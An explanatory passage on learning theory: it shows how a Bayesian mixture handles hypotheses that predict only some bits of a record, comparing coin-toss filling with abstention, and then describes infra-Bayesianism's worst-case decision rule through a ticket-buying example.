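Just as a trader can leave most statements alone, a hypothesis can leave some of the data unpredicted. In the discussion of Manfred's post, jacob_cannell objected that predicting every observation wastes computation on details that hardly matter for the task. Manfred answered that a predictor can process the data first, for example by smoothing it or filtering out the noise, and apply induction to the result. Similarly, a curve fitted to scattered points predicts the smoothed data well without predicting the scatter.

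An ordinary mixture can't include a hypothesis that predicts only some observations, because Bayes's rule needs a probability for every observation. One remedy is to assign probability 1/2 to each value of any bit the hypothesis doesn't predict, but the mixture may then ignore useful predictions from other hypotheses. Suppose a record has 1,000 bits, each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, and 90% of the odd-numbered bits are 0s. One hypothesis predicts only the even-numbered bits, and another predicts only the odd-numbered bits. With this remedy, the first has a total log loss of 500 bits and the second about 734. The mixture soon gives nearly all its weight to the first hypothesis and ignores the second, even when predicting odd-numbered bits.

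Letting a hypothesis abstain works better. For each bit, the predictor mixes only the hypotheses that make a forecast and leaves the weights of the others unchanged. This is equivalent to filling each gap with the mixture's own forecast. A hypothesis then has the same loss as the mixture wherever it abstains, so those losses cancel, and the usual regret bound applies to the bits it predicts. If both hypotheses start with weight 2^(−20), the mixture loses at most 20 bits on the copies and about 254 on the rest, for a total of about 274, which is little more than half of what it would lose with coin tosses. Under this rule, a hypothesis that is too slow for most of the record can still be used for the rest.

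Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, represents a partial hypothesis as a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis that each even-numbered bit is a copy becomes the set of all distributions in which this is true, with any probabilities for the odd-numbered bits. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

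Suppose someone sells tickets that pay $1 for a correct guess of the next bit. Before an even-numbered bit, the agent should buy a ticket for 60 cents, since it is sure to gain 40. Before an odd-numbered bit, it should refuse a ticket on a 0 even at 10 cents, because in the worst case the bit is certain to be a 1. An agent that treated the bit as a coin toss would buy that ticket and expect to gain 40 cents. Refusing is too cautious if the price has nothing to do with the bit, but it is wise if the seller has a faster computer and offers only losing tickets.
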